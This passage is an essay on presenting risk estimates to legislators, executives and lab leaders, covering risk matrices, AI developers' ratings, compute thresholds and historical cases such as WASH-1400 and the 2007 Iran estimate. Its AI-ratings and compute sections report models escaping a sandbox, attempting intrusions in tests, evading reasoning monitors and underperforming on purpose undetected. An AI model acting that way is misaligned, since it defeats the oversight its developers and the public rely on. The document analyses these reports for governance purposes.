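Even this grid guarantees only that red risks are larger than green ones. A yellow risk can be larger than a red one, because lines of equal expected loss curve down across the grid, while the edges of the squares are vertical or horizontal. Every risk with a likelihood below one in three is green, however severe, so a 2% chance of the worst outcome on the chart gets the same colour as a trivial nuisance. A matrix avoids ranking a smaller risk above a larger one only if likelihood and severity rise together, so that a risk higher on one axis is also higher on the other.

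Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using 12 infections that donated blood can carry. The more severe infections tended to be much rarer (a correlation of −0.81). Their matrix, which used scales that rose tenfold at each step, correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, but the "low" group covered a thousandfold range of expected losses. The reversals that Cox predicted appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points to fill a gap in the real data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. The test was small, and none of the infections fell into the "high" category, where a mistake would matter most.

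Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, lists the matrix's limitations but argues that it gives a workshop quick results and that the discussion it prompts can be more useful than the rating. That is a good reason to use a matrix while people are assessing risks, but the discussion does not help a board member who sees only the finished chart.

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested how well readers understand these charts in two online experiments with 2,699 people. They found that a matrix was not always better than plain text, and that people understood it better if the labels on its axes made unequal steps visible. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, counts 24 problems and would abandon matrices for fully quantitative methods. A company that is not ready for that can at least print its estimates of likelihood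 and loss beside each colour, so that readers can spot an error like the one in the example.

### What developers' ratings describe

AI developers rate their models in similar terms, but the ratings mean different things. Some describe what a model could do without safeguards, while others describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A rating can also commit the company to act.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "High" and "Critical" for capabilities that also act as triggers. The harms in question are death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's policy, which the company updated in April 2026. That policy uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk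 of severe harm. Anthropic's "low" rating for catastrophic misalignment is an estimate of remaining risk.

| Rating | What it describes | Does it allow for safeguards? | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A capability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | No | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A capability that could open a new route to severe harm | No | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified them |
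| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | A capability that could lead to severe harm | No | A review of the safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, "low" | The remaining risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Yes | A conclusion for leaders to weigh |

A model can have a severe capability rating while its developer judges the remaining risk low enough for release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, which was still in development. By 1 September the company was sure. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer behind it. But in *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced this result, OpenAI also judged that its new safeguards would "sufficiently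 minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it released Astra broadly two days later. In less than a month, the capability rating had gone from a possible "Critical" to a definite one, while OpenAI's case for release had become stronger.

A headline can easily merge the two ideas. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) presented a possible capability as a critical risk, although the article's summary quoted OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out". A legislator who saw only the headline might be baffled or alarmed when the company released the model four weeks later.

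Someone deciding whether to use Astra would learn more from the tests of its safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack, with its usual safeguards switched off. Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Less reassuringly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which staff monitor for signs of misbehaviour, and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. None of this affects the "Critical" rating. "Sufficiently minimize" is also a label, and neither post gives a probability that the safeguards will fail.

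These ratings measure different things and don't form a single scale. Astra's "Critical" rating is about what it could do in cyberattacks. The "low" rating for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is about the chance that it causes a catastrophe through misalignment despite Anthropic's precautions. An executive who put both on one colour chart might wrongly mark Astra red and Mythos 5.1 green. Mythos 5.1's ability to help a relative beginner make a known weapon also comes very close to OpenAI's definition of "High" for biology and chemistry. The same model could therefore be "High" on one company's scale and "low" on another's without either company being wrong. METR notes in its comparison of developers' policies that each developer takes a distinct approach to managing risk.

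Even one company's ratings can change meaning. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI scored models before and after safeguards, and allowed release only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or below. "Critical" now describes a model before safeguards, so anyone who remembers the old rule could wrongly think OpenAI broke it by releasing a "Critical" model. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework adds a second set of names. It calls the top level of cyber capability "Tier 3" and describes it in almost the same words as "Critical", but counts much smaller harms as severe. The names may change again, because OpenAI is rewriting the older policy.

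Triggers also depend on accurate ratings. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. A lab leader deciding how widely to apply the monitoring needs that figure as well as the rating.

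A summary can avoid most of these misreadings by stating the model's capability and the remaining risk separately. For Astra, it could read: "The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI considers its safeguards strong enough for release, but its summary gives no probability that they will fail."

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators need a rule that developers can apply before there is a model to test. The EU and California both chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

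Engineers can estimate the total for a standard language model with a simple formula:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the EU's threshold, so the developer would have to treat the model as a presumed systemic risk there. It is only about a third of California's threshold, so the model would not count as a frontier model under California's law.

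The number of operations used to train a model is a stand-in for its capability, which is a stand-in for risk. This made sense because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and because developers know roughly how large a run will be before they pay for it. The thresholds also reflect when officials chose them. The largest models of 2023 took about 10^25 operations to train. President Biden's executive order on AI that October used a threshold of 10^26, which was higher than the total for any model known at the time. The order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters evidently did not think that size alone determined danger.

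Newer methods have weakened the link between training compute and capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in just over three years, and would fall outside California's definition long before that. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an existing model, but on its face it does not add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total.

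Neither law counts the computation a model uses after release. Many current models improve their answers by reasoning at length before replying, and companies can run hundreds of copies together. A count of training operations would be the same for one agent as for the hundreds that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

These are serious problems for anyone who uses the threshold to measure danger, but they matter less if it only determines which developers must examine their models closely. If a harmless model falls above the line, its developer has to do an unnecessary assessment. It is worse for a dangerous model to fall below the line, and the EU has a partial remedy: the European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk. A developer can also argue that a model above the line does not belong there. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend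 each year whether to update the definition.

Another advantage of using training compute instead of capability tests is that a model cannot deliberately lower the figure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, as a subject for research. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without being caught, according to the company's safety overview. A legislator who replaced the compute threshold with a test score would make the law depend on a measurement that some models may be able to falsify. Using compute first and capability tests second avoids relying entirely on either. OpenAI already treats them separately, since its Frontier Governance Framework depends on legal compute thresholds and its Preparedness Framework does not.

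An aide briefing a legislator on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations should write that the developer must assess it, not that it is dangerous. The aide should also not describe models below that threshold as safe, especially those that specialise in a field such as biology.

### Estimates in place of labels

An analyst can estimate the risk itself instead of looking for a better label. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and combines their probabilities. For an AI model, the steps might be that an attacker gets past the model's refusals (10%), monitoring then misses the attack (20%), and the attack then causes serious harm (5%). Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm per attempt.

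Setting out the steps also lets readers question the assumptions, which they cannot do if they see only "low". They can ask, for example, whether the two safeguards share a weakness. If the trick that defeats the refusals always defeats the monitoring as well, the second probability is 100% and the overall chance rises to 0.5%.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors trace how a system's capabilities, knowledge and tools could each lead to harm in the wider world. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook then combines the results in a report card.

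Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to AI than to a power grid. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a grid into generators, transformers and breakers. AI systems can also fail in ways that no one listed in advance. The probabilities in the workbook therefore depend heavily on judgment, and overconfident analysts will produce report cards that overstate how much is known. A written record of each step at least lets other people find the weak steps.

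Developers are moving partly in this direction. OpenAI already estimates probability and severity for most of its risk categories, but its published tiers describe capabilities rather than probabilities. It also wants safety cases for its frontier training runs, but calls them "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

Broad bands would improve on "medium", but they still omit details that some readers need. A probability of 1–10% and a loss of $1–10 billion allow an expected loss anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. In the earlier invented example, the best estimate was a 2% chance of a serious incident, which falls in the 1–10% band. The legislator's decision threshold was 0.4%, below the whole band, so the band alone would be enough to support the reporting duty. The lab leader's threshold of 1.25% and the executive's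 of 5.6% both lie inside the band, so these two readers would also need the 2% estimate.

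## Matching the period of the risk to the period of the decision

The 2% in that example is the chance of a serious incident at one developer in one year, and few decisions apply for exactly a year. A lab leader may be choosing safeguards for a model that will be obsolete in two months, while a legislator may be voting for a law that stays in force for decades. The same risk can look negligible over two months and alarming over ten years.

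### Converting a risk from one period to another

If the yearly risk h is constant, and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of at least one incident in n years is

**1 − (1 − h)^n**

Here (1 − h)^n is the chance of getting through all n years without an incident. A risk of 1% a year comes to 3.9% over four years and 26% over thirty. In reverse, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, or 2.1% over two years.

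In the invented example, the 2% yearly risk converts as follows:

| Period | One developer | At least one of ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-month release cycle | 0.34% | 3.3% |
| Financial year | 2% | 18% |
| Four-year term of office | 7.8% | 55% |
| Decade | 18% | 87% |

The right row depends on how long the precaution works, which may differ from how long the reader will be in the job. The executive's safeguard had a decision threshold of 5.6% and was a poor purchase assuming it lasted one year. If it lasts three years, the relevant risk is 5.9%, and the safeguard just pays for itself before interest. The lab leader's $50 million delay was worthwhile because it removed 80% of a year's risk. If its benefit ends when the next model arrives two months later, the delay saves only about $13 million on average. A briefing that gives "a 2% chance" without a period could mislead both readers.

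Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the long-run figure. Suppose analysts see an 82% chance that the yearly risk is 0.2% and an 18% chance that it is 10%. The mean is still about 2%, but the ten-year risk is about 13%, not the 18% that a known yearly risk of 2% would give. If the rate is high, an incident will probably happen early, and the remaining years add little to the chance of having at least one. Analysts with a wide range of plausible yearly rates should therefore convert each rate separately and average the results, weighted by probability.

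### When the risk changes from year to year

A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for floods on a stable river. It is a poor one for AI, because next year's models will be able to do more, more people will use them, and developers will have changed the safeguards. The general formula gives each year its own risk:

**1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)**

With this formula, very different short-term risks can produce the same ten-year total. If a 10% risk over a decade is spread evenly, the risk in the first two years is 2.1%. If the yearly risk grows by half each year, the two-year risk is only 0.23%. If it halves each year, perhaps because safeguards improve after a dangerous start, the two-year risk is 7.6%. So nobody can work out the risk of the next release from a ten-year estimate alone, such as the one Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave in September 2026.

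Analysts can instead give a separate estimate for each period in which the reader has a decision to make, and say whether the risk is rising or falling. They can also tie estimates to capabilities. Suppose the risk is 0.5% a year with today's models but would be 4% a year with models that could run a research project unaided. If such models arrive halfway through a four-year term, the risk over the term is 8.8%. Projecting today's rate over the whole term would give 2%. A legislator who sees both figures can tell that the arrival date matters, and can ask for evidence about it.

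### How people judge distant and cumulative risks

Readers are unlikely to do these conversions well in their heads. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, found that people underestimated how much the chance of contraceptive failure grows over years of use. At a constant failure rate of 5% a year, about 40% of users would experience a failure within ten years.

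Presenting a risk over a longer period can change how people judge it. In 1978, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people viewed seat belts more favourably when they considered a lifetime of driving instead of a single trip. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found in 2006 that people saw a flood risk as more dangerous when they read its probability over a long period, such as 30 years, instead of one year. In slides for a flood forecasting workshop, Gutscher (2010) recommended using longer periods as one way to stop people underestimating small probabilities.

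The effect could fade with experience, since most years pass without a flood. Six later online experiments tested this with real money at stake. In most of them, participants chose 15 times between paying a small premium and taking a 1% chance of a much larger loss, and learned after each round whether the loss had occurred. Those who saw the cumulative probability chose protection more often, and the effect did not shrink over the rounds.

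Participants responded strongly to the size of the cumulative probability, though somewhat less so when the period was longer. Writers can exploit this by quoting the risk over thirty years to win support for a precaution, or the risk per month to weaken it. The safest choice is to give the yearly figure beside the figure for the period the decision covers.

Even readers who understand a distant risk may have little reason to act on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. It estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Executives face similar pressure from investors. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed more than 400 executives,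 and most said they would avoid starting a project that was worth more than it cost if doing so meant missing the current quarter's earnings forecast.

These studies concern incentives and stated intentions, so they do not show how much a politician or executive would discount a catastrophe ten years away. Officials do give the future some weight, since those in Toma and Bell's experiment responded most to how long a programme's benefits lasted. Legislators may be more likely to act on a distant risk if the briefing identifies something that will happen during their term, such as the last date on which a cheap precaution would still work.

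### Doubling times and worst cases in the Covid-19 pandemic

British ministers had to make decisions on a much shorter timescale in early 2020. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its *Module 2 Report* on political decisions in November 2025. In a statement on the report, she said that all four UK governments knew the "reasonable worst case scenario", in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, with a very significant loss of life. But she called February 2020 "a lost month". Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, according to The Doctor, a magazine of the British Medical Association.

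How soon ministers had to act depended on how fast infections were growing, which the 80% figure did not show. If infections double every d days, waiting t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). A week's delay doubles infections if the doubling time is seven days and quadruples them if it is three and a half days.

By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The UK government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory measures had started sooner. The inquiry found similar delays that autumn. The Welsh government, for example, was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not start its two-week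 "firebreak" until 23 October.

Some of the people in charge found the concepts difficult. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, quotes a private note from July 2020 in which Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Vallance also told the inquiry that he did not think Johnson was uniquely unable to grasp such ideas. He wrote the note four months after the first lockdown, so it is weak evidence that this misunderstanding caused the delay in March.

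Other causes were too little testing to see how far the virus had spread in the UK and mistakes by scientific advisers. According to BBC News, the inquiry criticised Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, for preferring to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic.

Ministers also confused forecasts with scenarios. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, while a scenario shows what would happen under stated conditions. A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. In autumn 2020, the government publicly used such scenarios, still in draft, to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions, although Whitty said the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions".

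Matthew Keeling, a professor at the University of Warwick, told the inquiry that politicians often asked questions no model could answer, and that modellers often struggled to explain uncertainties clearly. openDemocracy reported that Graham Medley, who chaired the government's modelling group, testified that ministers had not told the group what policies they planned or what outcome they would count as a success. The modellers therefore could not fit their work closely to the decision.

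Hallett recommends a short course in modelling concepts for ministers and officials at the start of an emergency. That would help, but advisers could also do the conversion themselves. "Cases double every four days" requires the reader to calculate. "At this rate, hospitals will be full in 16 days, and restrictions take two weeks to reduce admissions" shows that there are two days left to decide. (These figures are invented.)

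### Disputes over the inquiry's findings

Johnson called the report "hopelessly incoherent" and complained that it left open whether lockdowns were worthwhile, according to Nation.Cymru. The inquiry concluded that by the time the governments imposed the March lockdown, they were right to do so, because they had left themselves no acceptable alternative. That conclusion is narrower than a full comparison of the costs and benefits of lockdowns, so part of Johnson's complaint stands. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former adviser, accused the inquiry of "coverups and rewriting history".

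The inquiry's best-known number comes from its executive summary, which stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, wrote to the inquiry that this wording overstated the certainty of the result. It also found that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore not an estimate of the deaths ministers could have prevented by imposing a lockdown on 16 March.

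The estimate comes from a 2021 paper by Knock and colleagues in *Science Translational Medicine*. They calculated that the earlier measures could have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). So even if the model's assumptions were right, the measures could plausibly have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, argue that those assumptions are untestable. They also point out that the inquiry criticised ministers for treating scenarios as forecasts, then presented a "what if" as settled history. Their claim that the modelling never appeared in a scientific journal seems to be wrong, given the 2021 paper.

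In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and blamed the wording on condensing 800 pages. The main report had used "estimated" and "could have". Connah maintained that the finding on timing stands because it draws on all the evidence, and noted that the paper had not made clear that the model also moved the voluntary measures. That is a fair defence of the conclusion, but the many readers who saw only the summary got a firmer claim than the evidence supported. The inquiry has since introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries.

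### How fast an AI assessment ages

AI capabilities have also been growing exponentially, though over months instead of days. METR tracks them with a task-length horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, METR reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two.

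The growth rate has changed. In a January update, METR (2026) noted that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or roughly elevenfold in two years. Anyone who planned on that older trend would now greatly underestimate growth.

The measurements are also rough. METR's upper bound for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times its best estimate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. But at the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months and triple in about six, so an old figure's age can easily cause more error than the original measurement did. The tests also become outdated. METR (2026) observed in a February progress report that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it has had to build longer ones.

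Legislation moves much more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Even at the older, slower rate, horizons would have grown about 160-fold between those dates. The original proposal had no specific rules for such models, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The dates in California's two 2026 bills are 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2029. If the current trend continues, horizons will be about 13 times as long as in November 2026 by the first date and about 130 times as long by the second.

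The trend could slow, and a period ten times as long does not mean ten times the risk. Better safeguards can reduce the risk while capability grows. Still, a legislator should not assume that test results for today's models will hold for the models a new law eventually covers.

### A date, an expiry condition and triggers for revision

An analyst can estimate how long a conclusion will last by asking how much growth in capability it could withstand:

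**Shelf life = doubling time × log₂(growth the conclusion can withstand)**

| Growth in horizon the conclusion can withstand | Shelf life at a 3.6-month doubling time | Shelf life at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Threefold | 5.7 months | 11 months |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 23 months |
| Hundredfold | 24 months | 47 months |

If a safeguard would probably still hold against a model with three times today's horizon, the conclusion is good for less than six months. OpenAI checks every six months whether to update its Model Reports, which is about the longest interval that would suit this conclusion. Analysts will often have to guess how much growth a conclusion can withstand, and capability can jump when a new model arrives, so the formula gives the latest date for a review but doesn't guarantee that the conclusion will hold until then.

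Every version of an analysis should carry the date of its evidence, which may be months before publication. It also needs an expiry condition, after which nobody should rely on its conclusion without a new analysis. This can be a calendar date or a capability limit, whichever is reached first. Events such as a serious incident, a failed safeguard or a shorter doubling time should trigger an earlier revision, and someone has to be responsible for watching for them.

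Readers also need to know what happens if the analysis expires before anyone replaces it. The existing precautions should normally stay in place, because otherwise a developer could escape them by delaying the next assessment.

A lab leader can act on triggers within hours. An executive can write them into a contract, for example by requiring the supplier to report a serious incident or a change of model. A legislator cannot pass a new law every six months, so the law needs to include a way to update it. California's annual recommendation on its definition of a frontier model helps keep the law current, but lawmakers would still have to pass any change. They could instead let a regulator adjust technical thresholds within fixed limits, though they would give up some control.

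An estimate should also carry a warning if it extends past its expiry date. An estimate of a 2% risk over the next year covers months in which people will be using models that nobody has tested yet. A safer version, again with invented details, is: "We tested this model in early November 2026. We estimate a 1% chance of a serious incident by 30 April 2027. This estimate does not apply after that date, or to any model with more than three times this model's task-length horizon. We will revise it sooner if a safeguard fails."

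## What summaries leave out, and who else reads them

A week after reading that four-sentence statement, a legislator may remember only that the risk was small, and will probably have forgotten the expiry date and the limit on the model's task-length horizon. If the legislator then describes the statement to a colleague, or a journalist gets hold of the page, people who never saw those conditions may apply the conclusion to other models and later years. Adding more caveats will not prevent this, because readers forget caveats first. It helps more to put the few caveats that change the meaning where readers are likely to keep them.

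### What readers remember

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that readers form two memories of a text at once, a verbatim memory of its exact words and numbers and a gist memory of its general meaning. The verbatim memory fades faster. Even while adults can still recall the numbers, they tend to decide by the gist, which can be as crude as "some risk" or "no risk".

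Much of the evidence comes from a well-known choice between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, but most people prefer the first. Reyna and Brainerd propose that people reduce the choice to "save some" against "maybe save some, maybe save nobody". When researchers delete the words about saving nobody, the preference largely disappears, even though the expected number saved is the same. David Mandel proposes instead that many people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better. The experiments are therefore consistent with Reyna and Brainerd's theory but don't prove it.

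Experience does not seem to protect readers from the effects of wording. In 2014 Reyna and colleagues gave 30 problems of this kind to intelligence agents and college students. The wording swayed the agents more than the students, and the agents were more confident in their answers.

David Broniatowski, an engineer who studies decision-making, applied the theory to intelligence reports in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (2019). He argues that analysts should state the bottom line as well as the precise details, because readers can easily misinterpret details without context. For example, an analyst could tell a lab leader, "The chance of a serious incident this year is 2%, which is high enough to justify the delay." Without the second half, the lab leader might remember only that 2% is a small number. The article draws on laboratory studies and past cases, so it cannot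 show how often officials misremember real reports.

If the theory is right, the first sentence matters most because it does the most to form the gist. A caveat that only adjusts the estimate can come later, but a caveat about what the conclusion covers often has to go in the first sentence, because without it the gist may be wrong. Two government reports show what can happen when such a caveat appears in a footnote instead.

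### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely serious accidents were at nuclear power plants. Congress needed the answer to decide whether to extend the law that limits the nuclear industry's liability. But the commission also promoted nuclear power, and some of its officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, an account by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over reactor regulation in January 1975 and published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had led 60 people on the project for three years.

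US commercial reactors of the kind the team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents. It used an early form of probabilistic risk assessment, which set out the steps to an accident in two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it.

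The executive summary mostly compared reactor accidents with other dangers. According to the summary, the 100 plants the team expected to be running by about 1980 were 10,000 times less likely to kill large numbers of people than other accidents and disasters. It put an American's yearly chance of death at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents.

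A footnote explained that the charts counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team left out later deaths because it had no comparable figures for the long-term effects of other accidents. But radiation can also kill through cancer decades later. The summary mentioned these cancers and described the increase as hard to detect even after a large accident. An increase that is hard to detect can still include a great many deaths. Among ten million people, roughly two million will eventually die of cancer, so an accident that caused 20,000 more deaths would raise the total by only 1%.

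The NRC broadened the comparison when it announced the study. The summary had compared only accidents that kill large numbers of people, but in its press release the NRC described reactors as 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents" of any size. The team had written that it made no judgment on whether the risk was acceptable, but that sentence came after all the charts. The NRC's chairman praised the study for its "overall conclusion" that the risk was very low compared with others.

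Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and the study a substantial advance. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, because it found errors in both directions. For example, the study's team had dealt poorly with single causes that can disable several systems at once, but had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. But the reviewers were certain that the study's error ranges greatly understated the uncertainty.

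They judged the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". It understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty about their probability, and the public and policymakers read it far more than any other part. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that nobody should have attached it to the report.

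On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent three congressional committees a statement in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. It told staff to send the Lewis report with every future copy of the study, but let them keep using the method to compare designs and types of accident.

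Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The main report had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to meltdown risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation still gave these causes too little priority.

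Regulators needed that ranking of causes far more than a comparison with lightning. A better summary might not have prevented the accident, since the NRC had had the main report for more than three years and could have acted on it. But the summary also damaged the useful part of the study. An official recalled that the commission's disavowal "had a chilling effect on the staff", and risk assessment regained favour only after inquiries into the accident called for more of it.

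The reassuring conclusion may still have been right about early deaths. Even if accidents were 100 times more likely than the team estimated, reactors would still have been 100 times less likely than the other hazards to kill many people quickly. But the comparison could not support the broader conclusion many readers drew, that reactors were safer than almost everything else.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

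Rasmussen's summary misled the public it was meant for. In 2007, US intelligence agencies wrote about Iran for specialists, but the public read the result too. Gregory Treverton, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes the careful work involved in *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), a case study for the CIA. Members of Congress had asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran because they feared that President Bush was preparing for war. Analysts had almost finished it in June 2007 when important new information arrived. They spent months checking whether Iran had planted the information, and the final estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes.

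The agency heads approved the estimate on 27 November. They began the meeting by deciding not to publish even the key judgments. They also chose to lead with the biggest change since 2005, so the first key judgment was, with high confidence, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant work on weapon design and secret work on uranium, not the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared as civil. But the United States and the UN Security Council were trying to stop that enrichment, because obtaining the material for a bomb takes longer than designing one. Readers who read further could find less reassuring information.

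| Question | Answer in the key judgments | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Is Iran designing a weapon? | It stopped in 2003 | Opening clause |
| Has it given up the idea? | No, it is at least keeping the option open | Second clause |
| Is it still enriching uranium? | Yes | Third and fourth judgments |
| When could it have enough for a bomb? | Probably between 2010 and 2015 | A bullet point under the third judgment |

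The new information had not changed the analysts' view of how soon Iran could have enough material. Policymakers wanted to know how worried to be about Iran's nuclear work as a whole, and the opening clause was a poor guide to that.

The decision not to publish lasted less than a week. Officials briefed Bush on 28 November and delivered the estimate to Congress on Saturday 1 December. Over the weekend Bush decided to release the key judgments, which came out on Monday. The United States had used its earlier assessment to win support abroad, so it arguably owed other countries the correction. Bush and Vice President Cheney also expected a leak. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, could not have the text rewritten for the public, because members of Congress would have compared the versions and accused the White House of manipulation, as critics had over the 2002 white paper on Iraq.

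Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. This was odd, because the analysts had concluded that Iran stopped its weapons work mainly in response to international pressure. Bush had an interest in blaming the estimate, however. It may have slowed the push for sanctions, but the Security Council still adopted more in March 2008.

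Senior intelligence officials repeated the judgment's main findings until at least 2012, and new evidence tended to confirm them. But the summary failed because it was written for specialists, who already knew that Iran was enriching uranium and why that mattered, and wanted to know what had changed. Other readers needed the present situation first, as in "Iran is still enriching uranium, the slowest step towards a bomb, but we judge with high confidence that it stopped designing a weapon in 2003."

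Treverton recommends that a narrow estimate open with a "flashing light warning" of what it does not cover. The scope note in the Iran estimate instead promised a general assessment of the country's nuclear intentions and capabilities. Treverton also advises analysts to assume that key judgments will become public. Keeping the Iran judgments secret would probably have made matters worse, since the opening clause would have leaked and officials could not have explained it. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, drew a similar lesson and told analysts that key judgments must "tell the whole story in context".

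Hadley suggested a chart that gives each question a slice sized by its importance and marks what is known and unknown. "Is Iran enriching?" would have had a bigger slice than "Is Iran weaponising?" Nobody seems to have tested such a chart, but drawing one would at least make writers notice that their first sentence covers the smaller question. Treverton also advises warning the administration early about surprising conclusions, which raises the separate question of how closely analysts and policymakers should work together.

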